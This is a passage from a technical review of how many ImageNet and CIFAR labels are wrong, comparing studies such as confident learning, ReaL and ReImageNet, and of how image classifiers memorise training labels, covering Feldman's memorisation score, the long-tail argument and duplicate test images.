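- wrong labels: 0.109 × 28.3% + 0.891 × 6.9% = 9.2% of all images
- multi-label images: 0.109 × 13.1% + 0.891 × 9.1% = 9.5% of all images

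So about half of the "20%" is incomplete labels. The total here is 19% because the reviewers found fault with fewer of the flagged images than the workers did. The 9.2% estimate depends heavily on 69 wrong labels found among 1,000 unflagged images, so from sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 11%.

By the same arithmetic, confident learning missed two-thirds of ImageNet's wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues did not repeat the expert review on CIFAR, so their CIFAR counts are best read as minimums. The true numbers could be much higher, although CIFAR-10's ten distinct classes leave less room for mistakes that a network would also make.

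### Offering more alternatives

In the confident learning study, workers saw one alternative label per image. Beyer and colleagues offered more when they made ReaL ("reassessed labels"), a new set of labels for the whole validation set. They began with suggestions from 19 networks. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 images, and the researchers then looked for a small group of networks that had suggested nearly all of the experts' labels. Six networks covered 97%, with an average of 7.4 candidate labels per image.

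Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review if all six networks agreed with it. That left 24,889 images to check, about half of the total. Nobody checked the images where all six networks had learned the same mistake as the original labels, which may include many of the kayaks labelled "canoe".

Five raters judged each of the remaining images and answered yes, no or maybe for every candidate label. A majority vote would have missed 28% of the labels the experts found. The researchers did better with a statistical method that estimates each rater's reliability. For animals, they also counted the original label as a sixth rater's answer, because the raters were not experts on species and the websites the pictures came from sometimes had expert knowledge. This makes it harder for ReaL to overturn an animal's original label.

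ReaL has at least one label for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. Volkov and colleagues later sorted these labels and found 4,531 images, or 9% of the validation set, whose ReaL labels don't include the original. Counting the images with no label as wrong too raises the rate to 15%, but some of those may have an acceptable original label that the raters were not sure enough about.

The rule for turning votes into errors can matter even more. Tsipras and colleagues had nine workers answer each question in their labelling test. For 150 of the 10,000 images, no worker accepted the original label when it was shown alone, and for another 119, none chose it from a side-by-side list. Together these are 2.7% of the images. When Volkov and colleagues sorted the same annotations, the labels the workers settled on left out the original label for 14.8% of the images. The label workers most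 often chose for the main object differs from the original about 20% of the time.

None of these figures is a good estimate of the error rate. A count that requires all the workers to reject a label misses any mistake that one careless worker accepted. A count based on the most popular answer includes a correctly labelled terrier if most workers took it for another breed. And a label isn't wrong just because workers chose a different object as the main one.

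The lowest count comes from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), for which Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had trained labellers annotate 20,000 of the validation images. The labellers' accepted labels leave out the original one for only 457 images (2.3%), and another 451 images have no label. These labels may be too generous, since Volkov and colleagues suspect that earlier studies accepted some labels that a stricter class definition would rule out. They also omit some acceptable labels. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed the mistakes that a few of the best networks still made by multi-label standards, and judged nearly half of them to be acceptable answers.

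### Wild animals and renamed classes

*Bugs in the Data*, a study by ecologists, found that 12% of the images in ImageNet's wild-animal classes had wrong labels. Those classes cover only about a quarter of ImageNet, so the match with the 12% that Volkov and colleagues report for the whole validation set is a coincidence.

An error rate also depends on what the class names mean. Most of the images in the "black-footed ferret" class show domestic ferrets, so their labels are wrong if the class keeps that name. Kisel and colleagues renamed the class "domestic ferret", which made most of the labels right.

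An expert had assigned 159 validation images to weasel, mink, polecat or domestic ferret. With the new name, the original labels are right for 112 of them, an error rate of 30%. But 40 of those 112 are domestic ferrets that had the label "black-footed ferret". Under the old name these would count as wrong too, and the same expert judgements would give an error rate of about 55%.

Which rate is more useful depends on whether the model uses class names. If a network learns from the pictures alone, the class is defined by the kind of animal in those pictures.

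### ReImageNet

The most thorough count comes from ReImageNet, a new set of validation labels which Volkov and colleagues described in an August 2026 paper. Seven people annotated all 50,000 images, including those where networks agreed with the original label. They were not experts in most of the subjects, though some knew a lot about rocks, dogs or cars. The researchers trained them on classes chosen for their difficulty and let them start only when their work was good enough.

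Nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, so the researchers divided them into 97 groups of related classes. The median group has seven classes, and the largest has 59, all birds. Before labelling any images in a group, the annotator looked through the pictures, read about the subject, and wrote a working definition of each class in a shared table. This reverses the original procedure, in which workers got a definition and looked for pictures that matched it. The class "ear, spike" is supposed to mean the grain-bearing part of a cereal plant, but most of its pictures show corn.

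For each image, the annotators drew a box around every relevant object and gave it one or more labels. To help them, an object detector proposed up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, listed its 20 most likely classes beside example images. Annotators could mark an object as "not sure" for later review or record that the image showed none of the thousand classes. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images in secret, to see whether they agreed.

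These checks kept turning up cases that the instructions did not cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. The researchers revised the rules as the work went on, and added tags for things like toys, drawings and reflections. The results were:

| Valid labels in the image | Original label is one of them | Original label is not |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 (57.4%) | 2,763 (5.5%) |
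| More than one | 15,279 (30.6%) | 1,387 (2.8%) |
| None | – | 1,886 (3.8%) |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 wrong labels, or 12.1% of the images. In 8.3% of the images, the original label is wrong and another ImageNet class is right. In another 3.8%, no ImageNet class is right. Only 57% of the images fit the usual assumption that an image has one correct label and the dataset gives it.

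A third of the images in ReImageNet have more than one valid label, compared with 15% in ReaL, 18% in Shankar and colleagues' set and 22% in Tsipras and colleagues' set. Volkov and colleagues attribute ReImageNet's high rate to its original instructions, which told annotators to label every object they could find, including tiny ones they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. The number of labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the researchers later limited labels to objects that stand out at first sight.

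The figure also includes single objects with several names. An agaric is a kind of mushroom, and both are ImageNet classes, so every agaric automatically gets both labels. A woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool". In 912 of the 16,666 multi-label images, all the labels belong to one box. Half of the multi-label images have exactly two labels, and 970 have six or more.

The 12% is less disputable, because annotators can decide whether the original label fits without finding everything else in the picture. It is higher than the 9.2% from Northcutt and colleagues' reviewers, who compared the original label with only one other class and so may have accepted some labels that look wrong beside the full list of classes. The ReImageNet annotators also spent much longer learning each class.

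The count could still be too low for animals. In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues reported earlier results from the same project, which covered 625 classes and left out most wild animals. They found that 4,317 of 31,250 labels were wrong, or 13.8%. If that count has hardly changed since, the other 375 classes contain about 1,700 of the 6,036 wrong labels, an error rate of 9%. The ecologists found an error rate of 12% in the wild-animal classes. Non-experts probably missed some of these mistakes, because someone who can't tell two snakes apart has little reason to overrule the original label.

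Volkov and colleagues also estimate errors in ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 newer test images that Recht and colleagues collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Two very different models predicted the same label for 6,801 of these images, and that prediction conflicted with the ImageNetV2 label 11.2% of the time. When the same two models agreed on an ImageNet image, they were wrong only 4.7% of the time by the new labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference, equivalent to 436 images, to faults in ImageNetV2 and call this count a lower bound. It may not be a lower bound, because the calculation assumes that the models make mistakes equally often on both sets, and ImageNetV2 is generally harder for networks. ImageNetV2 also has only one label per image, so some of the 436 may be multi-label images for which the models predicted another object.

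### Whether model suggestions bias the new labels

Models helped produce nearly all of these new labels, and people may accept a suggested label they would not have thought of themselves. Kisel and colleagues took this risk because the suggestions stopped annotators from overlooking objects. They also tested how reliable the annotators' own corrections were.

They took the 2,972 images whose original label the annotators had replaced with at least one other. For each image, they showed annotators four answers in random order, without saying where each answer came from: the original label, the new label or labels, and predictions from two models, GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures.

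For about half of these images, GPT-4o gave a valid ImageNet class that was not among the new labels. Where the annotators had originally given such an image a single label, they now adopted GPT-4o's answer 53% of the time, alone or together with their own. They rejected GPT-4o's answer and kept some or all of their own 31% of the time. Their first correction was completely wrong in 51% of these disputed cases, which means that at least a quarter of all single-label corrections were wrong.

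That is a high error rate for trained annotators, but these were the hardest images in the set. A wrong correction also doesn't make the original label right. If someone changes "pier" to "viaduct" and later to "suspension bridge", the image counts as mislabelled after both changes. The second pass therefore raises more doubt about the replacement labels than about the total number of errors. It included only images whose original label the annotators had rejected, so it could not reveal wrong labels they had accepted the first time.

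The annotators rejected GPT-4o's answer in many of the disputed cases, so they did not simply follow it. But no separate group checked the same images without seeing its predictions, so we cannot tell how many of the changes were real improvements and how many came from annotators accepting a plausible suggestion. This matters most when the labels are later used to test GPT-4o or similar models. Volkov and colleagues are now rechecking the full set with such models' help, and expect only minor changes.

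### CIFAR's own errors

CIFAR has had much less attention than ImageNet. Besides Northcutt and colleagues' check of flagged images, the main recent attempt is REVEAL. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to both CIFAR test sets, ImageNet and three other datasets. REVEAL gets most of its labels from models. Four vision-language models (trained on both pictures and text) predicted which classes appeared in each image. The researchers combined these predictions with the original label and the output of two error-detection programs, one of which was confident learning.

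Each source's vote had a weight based on its estimated accuracy on the first 100 images. On CIFAR-10 the original label had the highest weight, 0.975, and the vision-language models had weights between 0.65 and 0.82. A class went into the final set if its weighted votes added up to at least 0.9 and it was among the top three.

REVEAL found 38 wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 test set (0.38%) and 552 in the CIFAR-100 test set (5.5%). These figures are close to Northcutt and colleagues' 54 and 585, but they aren't independent confirmation, because both studies used confident learning to look for errors.

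Pang and colleagues also report that 13% of the CIFAR-10 images and 61% of the CIFAR-100 images have missing labels. These figures don't measure how many images show several classes, because votes from two vision-language models were enough to add a class, and the models often named classes that were not there. One labelled an oak tree "apple" because apples grow in similar places. Pang and colleagues say that in datasets with few classes, several labels on an image often reflect the models' uncertainty rather than several things in the picture. On ImageNet, where one model's vote was enough, REVEAL found missing labels in 70% of the images.

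Workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study checked 275 flagged CIFAR-10 images and found none with two valid classes. Among 2,235 flagged CIFAR-100 images, they found 20. CIFAR's student labellers were told to reject pictures with two equally prominent objects, which fits these low counts. CIFAR-100 probably has more than 20 multi-label images, since "forest" and "boy" can easily appear together, but people would need to check the unflagged images to get a reliable count.

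### New human labels for CIFAR

Some much higher "human error rates" for CIFAR come from datasets that replace the original labels with new ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* presents one such dataset, CIFAR-N. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 training image, and the researchers made five sets of labels from their answers, called CIFAR-10N. Three sets contain one worker's answer per image and differ from the original labels on 17% to 18% of images. A fourth uses the majority answer and differs on 9%. The "worst" set uses an answer that differs from the original label whenever any of the three workers gave one, and differs on 40%. CIFAR-100N has one worker's answer per image, and 40% of its labels differ from the originals.

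Those percentages measure how often hurried workers disagree with CIFAR's labels, not how often the labels are wrong. The 40% in CIFAR-10's "worst" set is also partly due to the selection rule, since no individual set of answers has a rate nearly that high.

*Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people classified each CIFAR-10 test image. The dataset was made to record how people's answers vary, so a blurred animal might be 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". On average, 95% of the answers matched the original label. The 5% disagreement rate is about nine times the error rate Northcutt and colleagues reported for the same images, because people misread small pictures far more often than the original labels are wrong.

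Individual workers disagreed with the original labels three to four times as often in CIFAR-10N as in CIFAR-10H, although both sets of pictures have the same source and the same ten classes. The difference must come mostly from the workers and how the researchers screened them. CIFAR-10N is suitable for someone who wants CIFAR-10 with realistic human mistakes, but describing it as CIFAR-10's natural noise would be inaccurate.

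### The counts side by side

The table leaves out CIFAR-N and CIFAR-10H because they do not measure errors in the original labels. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| Images | Study | What counts as wrong | Wrong (%) | Several valid labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Northcutt and colleagues, workers | Flagged, and fewer than 3 of 5 workers chose the original label | 5.8 | 1.2, included in the 5.8 |
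| ImageNet validation | Same answers | Most workers chose the other class or neither | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet validation, sample of 1,934 | Northcutt and colleagues, expert review | Reviewers chose the other class or neither, scaled up to all images | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| ImageNet validation | Beyer and colleagues | Original label not among the new ones | 9.1, or 15.4 with unlabelled images | 14.9 |
| ImageNet validation, 10,000 images | Tsipras and colleagues | No worker chose the original label | 2.7 | 21.6 |
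| ImageNet validation, 20,000 images | Shankar and colleagues | Original label not among the new ones | 2.3, or 4.5 with unlabelled images | 18.3 |
| ImageNet wild animals, 269 classes | *Bugs in the Data* | Ecologists judged the label wrong | 12 | – |
| ImageNet validation, 625 classes | Kisel and colleagues | Original label not valid, or no valid class | 13.8 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet validation | Volkov and colleagues | Original label not valid, or no valid class | 12.1 | 33.3 |
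| ImageNet validation | Pang and colleagues | Weighted vote, mostly of models | 13.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10 test | Northcutt and colleagues | Flagged, and fewer than 3 of 5 workers chose the original label | 0.54 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 test | Same answers | Most workers chose the other class or neither | 0.22 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 test | Pang and colleagues | Weighted vote, mostly of models | 0.38 | – |
| CIFAR-100 test | Northcutt and colleagues | Flagged, and fewer than 3 of 5 workers chose the original label | 5.9 | 0.2, included in the 5.9 |
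| CIFAR-100 test | Same answers | Most workers chose the other class or neither | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 test | Pang and colleagues | Weighted vote, mostly of models | 5.5 | – |

The best current estimate of wrong labels in the ImageNet validation set is 12%, because people compared every image with many classes. Reasonable estimates are a few tenths of a per cent for CIFAR-10 and roughly 4% to 6% for CIFAR-100, although both could rise if someone reviewed the unflagged images.

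### Training sets

All of these counts come from validation or test images. Error rates are much less certain for the training sets, whose labels a network might memorise.

The CIFAR-10 training set probably has about the same share of wrong labels as the test set, because the same students labelled all the images and Krizhevsky drew the test images at random from each class. Between 0.22% and 0.54% of the test labels are wrong, which would mean 110 to 270 wrong labels among the 50,000 training images. Li and colleagues audited a sample of 5,000 training images and flagged 0.2% of the original labels, which is in line with this estimate. The same reasoning gives roughly 1,800 to 2,900 wrong training labels for CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues flagged only 1% there, but their method often misses mix-ups between similar classes, and CIFAR-100 has many of those.

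ImageNet's training set is harder to judge. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the validation images are enough for studying systematic problems, because the organisers used the same procedure for both sets. That is fair for problems caused by the procedure, such as asking about one label at a time, but not for error rates in individual classes. Every validation image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, but most training images with that label show canoes, so the error rate for the class is far lower in the training set. For this reason, Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set.

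The available figures for ImageNet's training labels come from models, such as the roughly 10% of images that Beyer and colleagues removed in their clean-up. That share includes some of the network's mistakes and some multi-label images, and it misses wrong labels that the network had learned to reproduce. On the validation set, the predictions of a network of the same type differed from about 12% of the original labels. The training labels are therefore probably not much worse than the validation labels overall, though the network's predictions may match them more often simply because it learned from images collected in the same way.

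If the validation set's 12% applied to the training set, about 154,000 of the 1.28 million training labels would be wrong. Nobody has checked a large random sample of the training labels by hand. A random sample of 1,000 training images, reviewed as carefully as ReImageNet, would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about two percentage points.

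## Telling whether a label has been memorised, and whether memorising it helps

A network that reaches 100% training accuracy has fitted every label in its training set, right or wrong, so training accuracy can't show which labels it memorised. To test whether it memorised an image's label, researchers compare it with networks trained without that image. The comparison shows that networks memorise far more labels than there are wrong labels in the training set. Some of that memorisation improves accuracy on new images and some lowers it.

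### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the score that most later work uses. For image *i*, which shows *xᵢ* and has the label *yᵢ*, the score is

mem(*i*) = P[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] − P[*h*₋ᵢ(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*],

where *h* is a network trained on the whole training set and *h*₋ᵢ is a network trained in the same way on everything except image *i*. These are not the class probabilities that a network outputs. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random, so the same data produces a slightly different network each time. Each P is the share of those networks whose top prediction for the image is its label.

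Suppose the shares for three images come out like this:

| Image | Label | Trained with it | Trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | cat | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| A hairless cat seen from behind | cat | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| A typical cat | dog | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The networks fit all three labels. They would have predicted the first correctly without training on its image, but they needed to train on the other two images to predict their labels. The main difficulty in using the score is that the hairless cat and the mislabelled cat score nearly the same, although the hairless cat's label is correct and useful and the other is a mistake.

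The two images differ in what networks trained without them predict. Nearly all of these networks would classify the mislabelled animal as a cat, while their predictions for the hairless one might be spread over dogs, deer and frogs. Confident learning uses this difference, but the score doesn't reflect it, because it measures only how often the prediction matches the label.

A wrong label can also get a low memorisation score. ImageNet's kayaks labelled "canoe" get low scores because a network would predict "canoe" for most of them anyway. Two near-identical pictures with the same wrong label can both get low scores, because removing one leaves the other in the training set.

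Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers use "memorization" loosely, as a synonym for learning or fitting. When a paper reports that a network "memorised the training set", it may only mean that training accuracy reached 100%. This looser sense is still connected to the memorisation score, because, as Feldman points out, the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

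### Estimating the score

Calculating the score directly is hopeless. Leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn, and repeating each run often enough to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use every network for every image:

1. Pick a random 70% of the training images and train a network on them.
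2. Repeat this with a new random selection each time, until there are 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 or 2,000 for ImageNet.
3. For each image, separate the networks that trained on it from those that didn't. For CIFAR-100 that makes about 2,800 and 1,200.
4. Work out what share of each group predicts the image's label, and subtract.

With this many networks, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.02. But each network was trained on only 70% of the data, which leaves fewer images similar to each rare one for the network to learn from. The CIFAR-100 networks reached 72.3% test accuracy on the subsets and about 76% on the full training set, so the scores are probably about 0.04 too high on average.

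The method still takes a lot of computing time. Going by the training times Feldman and Zhang give, each CIFAR-100 network took about four hours on one Tesla P100 graphics processor, or 16,000 hours in all. Each ImageNet network took about 50 hours on eight processors, which adds up to 800,000 processor-hours, or 91 years on a single processor. They published the scores, so most researchers can use those.

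People who need scores for a different network usually reduce the computation by training fewer or smaller networks. Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022), in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-100. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, used 400 networks per setting. With 400 networks, the standard error of a single image's score can be over 0.05, which is fine for averages but a bit rough for judging individual images.

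Some substitutes for memorisation scores need only one training run. Garg and colleagues found that their curvature measure agrees well with the published scores. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) defines another substitute, cumulative sample loss, as an image's loss averaged over all training epochs. But Lukasik and colleagues tested several older substitutes and found that they do not capture how memorisation changes with network size.

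Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster way to estimate memorisation on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the whole dataset, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster than the full method, but it found only 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The earlier layers were trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

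### How much networks memorise

Those 18,099 images are 36% of the CIFAR-100 training set. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images score at least 0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, and *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) calls the usual 0.25 "rather arbitrary". But any reasonable cut-off gives a large number of images.

Most of the labels that score above 0.25 can't be wrong. CIFAR-100 probably has between 1,800 and 2,900 wrong training labels, so even if all of them scored above 0.25, they would be at most 16% of the images above that threshold. The share could be higher on ImageNet, where wrong labels could make up over a third of the high-scoring images if 12% of the training labels are wrong, as in the validation set. The real share is probably lower, because consistent mistakes get low scores.

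The other high-scoring images are unusual pictures and pictures that could belong to more than one class. If a network would call a particular laptop "notebook" half the time without training on that picture, the picture's label scores about 0.5 once the network has fitted it. High scores are therefore a poor way to identify label errors.

Memorisation scores don't depend much on the type of network, but they do vary with its size. Feldman and Zhang compared four types on CIFAR-100 and found that they memorise similar sets of images, with differences that mostly follow their accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues found that the average score on CIFAR-100 rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Once a network fits every training label, making it larger can only improve its predictions for images it hasn't trained on, which lowers the average score. On ImageNet, the networks never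 fitted every label, and the average kept rising.

The score also kept rising for some CIFAR-100 images after the average had started to fall, and many of those images were ambiguous or mislabelled. We should expect this for a cat labelled "dog", because a network that is better at recognising cats is less likely to predict "dog" without having trained on that picture.

### The long-tail argument

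The most accurate image classifiers memorise many labels that nothing else in the data supports, and Feldman argues that this often helps them classify new images. Each class contains many kinds of picture (birds in foliage, birds in flight, close-ups of beaks). A few kinds are common, and the many rare ones form the "long tail". A lot of these rare kinds will appear exactly once in a training set.

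Some of these single examples are outliers, and nothing like them will turn up again, so memorising their labels doesn't help. Others belong to kinds that make up around one in *n* of all pictures, and memorising the one example helps the network classify the next picture of that kind. A learning algorithm can't distinguish the two sorts from a single example, so it has to memorise the useless ones to get the benefit of the useful ones.

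Feldman makes this precise with a simplified model, in which the algorithm can't work out the label of one kind from the labels of the others. An algorithm's expected error is then at least

best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples it fails to fit),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is how common a kind is, as a fraction of all pictures. The chance that a kind appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is just the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once, or in other words, how often an average single example will be useful later.

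Feldman works through an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training images, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the training images are the only ones of their kind. An algorithm that guesses the labels of all the kinds that appear only once, among ten equally common classes, gets nine-tenths of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error, which is a large increase when the best possible error is about 15%, even though each memorised label contributes almost nothing. If the data had no kinds with frequencies around 1/*n*, τ₁ would be negligible, and so would the increase in error from not memorising.

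Real images don't fit the model exactly, because a hairless cat still shares some features with other cats. The argument applies even when a label may be wrong. Suppose a training set has a single picture of an unfamiliar animal, labelled "mink". That label is still the best guess available, so the algorithm should memorise it. Feldman's result covers this case as long as the given label is more likely to be correct than any other.

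Feldman's argument that memorising can help doesn't cover an ordinary cat labelled "dog". The network can learn the right label from thousands of other cats, so memorising the mistake is unnecessary, and Feldman says it can even be harmful. Networks memorise such labels anyway. Feldman's explanation is that benchmark datasets have few errors, mostly on unusual images, so researchers have ended up with training methods that memorise aggressively. That is believable for CIFAR-10, where at most a few labels in a thousand seem to be wrong. It fits ImageNet less well, because many of the pictures labelled "tiger cat" there are of tigers.

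### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing memorised images and training again. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. So memorised images help accuracy more than average ones, even though they include a lot of the wrong labels. The difference is only 0.8 points, but harm from the mislabelled images may partly cancel the benefit of the rare ones. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports a similar result for text. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% of examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

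A more direct test looks for the particular test images that benefit. The influence of a training image on a test image is the share of networks that classify the test image correctly when they trained on the training image, minus the share when they didn't. The networks from the memorisation estimate supply these numbers at little extra cost. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15:

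| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in them | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Test images with only one such partner | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

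This is much stronger evidence than the 0.8 points on ImageNet, since so few images account for so much accuracy. It doesn't show that memorising wrong labels helps, because Feldman and Zhang chose these training images for their good effect on correctly classified test images, and a cat labelled "dog" would rarely have that effect.

Memorised examples may also help a network with pictures that don't closely resemble any one of them. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, and mixed in handwritten characters that each appeared only once. Only networks that had memorised these single examples and processed each picture separately could then handle new inputs containing two of the characters. These are toy tasks, and it is unclear how much the result matters for photographs.

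### Test images that duplicate training images

One objection is that some of these pairs are the same photograph. If a test image has a copy in the training set, memorising the copy's label gives the right answer, but that isn't a useful skill. Feldman and Zhang acknowledge this problem, and found that influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session. Such pairs were especially common in CIFAR-100.

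Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, counted the CIFAR test images that have duplicates in the training set. They trained a small network on each CIFAR training set and used its internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. One person then checked the pairs from most to least similar, stopping after finding no duplicates in 20 pairs in a row. Most of the duplicates were the same shot with changes in colour, position or scale, which a simple comparison of pixels would miss. The count also included pairs of different photographs that look the same at first glance.

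In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one within the test set, together 3.3% of the test set. In CIFAR-100, the counts were 891 and 104, or 10%. Recht and colleagues reported about 800 for CIFAR-10, more than twice as many, perhaps because they counted looser matches or checked more candidate matches.

To get a fair test, Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR came from. They checked every candidate against its three closest neighbours in the existing data and followed the original CIFAR-10 labelling instructions. They call the results ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. According to their download page, the training sets are unchanged, so existing CIFAR networks can be tested on ciFAIR without retraining.

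Barz and Denzler trained six types of network, with these test errors (in per cent):

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet-272 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

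On average the error rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The order of the networks hardly changed.

Part of this rise seems to come from the replacement images being harder than the originals that stayed. ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the 286 CIFAR-10 test images with a twin in the training set, so deleting them would have raised its error from 5.26% to 5.41%. With the replacements, its error was 5.77%, which means it got about 16% of them wrong, three times its error rate on the remaining originals. On CIFAR-100, it got 2.9% of the duplicated images wrong. Deleting them would have raised its error by about 2.3 points, but Barz and Denzler measured a rise of 3.2 points. The replacements may be less typical of their classes, or some of their labels may be doubtful.

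Some of the 2.5-point gain that Feldman and Zhang measured on CIFAR-100 comes from duplicates, perhaps about 1 point. Across their datasets, fewer than a fifth of the pairs had influences above 0.4. If the same is true of CIFAR-100 alone, that is up to 200 pairs, and with an average influence of about 0.5 they would account for that 1 point. The ResNet-110 figures allow for a bigger effect. If, without the duplicates, ResNet-110 had misclassified the duplicated images as often as the others, its error would be 2.3 points higher, which is nearly the whole gain. That estimate is probably too high, because images copied around the web may well be easier than average, and Feldman and Zhang report that most of the pairs with lower influence are similar but separate photographs.

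The objection is therefore serious for CIFAR-100, where duplicates could explain anywhere from under half to most of the benefit. Repeating the removal experiment with ciFAIR-100 as the test set would narrow that range. The objection applies less to ImageNet, but the measured benefit there is also smaller.

### Suppressing memorisation without removing images

Another weakness of the removal experiments is that removing an image takes away everything a network could have learned from it, including ordinary features unrelated to memorising its label. A better test would keep all the images and stop the network from memorising them.

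Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They give every training image a second label, a random number that stays the same throughout training. A small extra layer, the random-label prediction head, is trained to predict this number from the features the main network computes for the image. Only the extra layer learns from the random numbers, so the measurement doesn't affect the main network. Because the numbers are unrelated to what is in the pictures, the head can only get them right if the features contain enough detail to identify individual images.

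For a ViT-B/32 network trained on ImageNet with its usual labels, the head correctly predicted about 70% of the random numbers by the end of training. Guessing would get almost none right, because there were 100,000 possible numbers. A head trained on the features of an untrained network failed, so the detail comes from training the network, not from the head itself.

The head's random-label accuracy measures whether the features identify an image, while Feldman's score measures whether predicting the image's label depends on having trained on that image. A typical cat can have features that distinguish it from every other cat and still get a memorisation score of zero. When Becker and colleagues compared the two measures on individual CIFAR-100 images, the correlation was only 0.08, even though repeated measurements of random-label accuracy agreed well with each other (about 0.9).

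The head can also reduce memorisation. Becker and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the main network to change its features whenever the head predicts a random number correctly. On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. As a check, they reshuffled the random numbers every epoch so the head had nothing to learn, and the gain disappeared.

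They then gave 10% of the ImageNet training images random wrong labels. The penalty reduced training accuracy on those images while accuracy on the others stayed high, and test accuracy improved substantially. Test accuracy peaked at a penalty strength that made the network fit the wrong labels much less often. This is good evidence that memorising random wrong labels is harmful and that a network can avoid it while still learning the correct ones. The special penalty isn't essential, because weight decay, a standard technique for keeping a network's weights small, reduced the fitting of wrong labels to almost nothing and improved test accuracy by a similar amount. These wrong labels were assigned at random, and natural errors on unusual images may be harder to separate from correct labels.

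On CIFAR-100 the penalty had the opposite effect, lowering test accuracy even when it was weak, while training accuracy stayed the same. Duplicates explain part of this, since features that identify an individual training image also make it easy to recognise its duplicate in the test set. When Becker and colleagues tested on ciFAIR-100, which removes these duplicates, the penalty still lowered test accuracy, but by less.

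Becker and colleagues see the remaining loss as support for the long-tail argument. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, against about 1,300 for ImageNet, so more of its images are the only ones of their kind. But the CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty removed detail from the features without stopping the networks from memorising labels. The networks kept fitting their training labels while test accuracy fell, which widened the gap between training and test accuracy and raised the average of Feldman's score.

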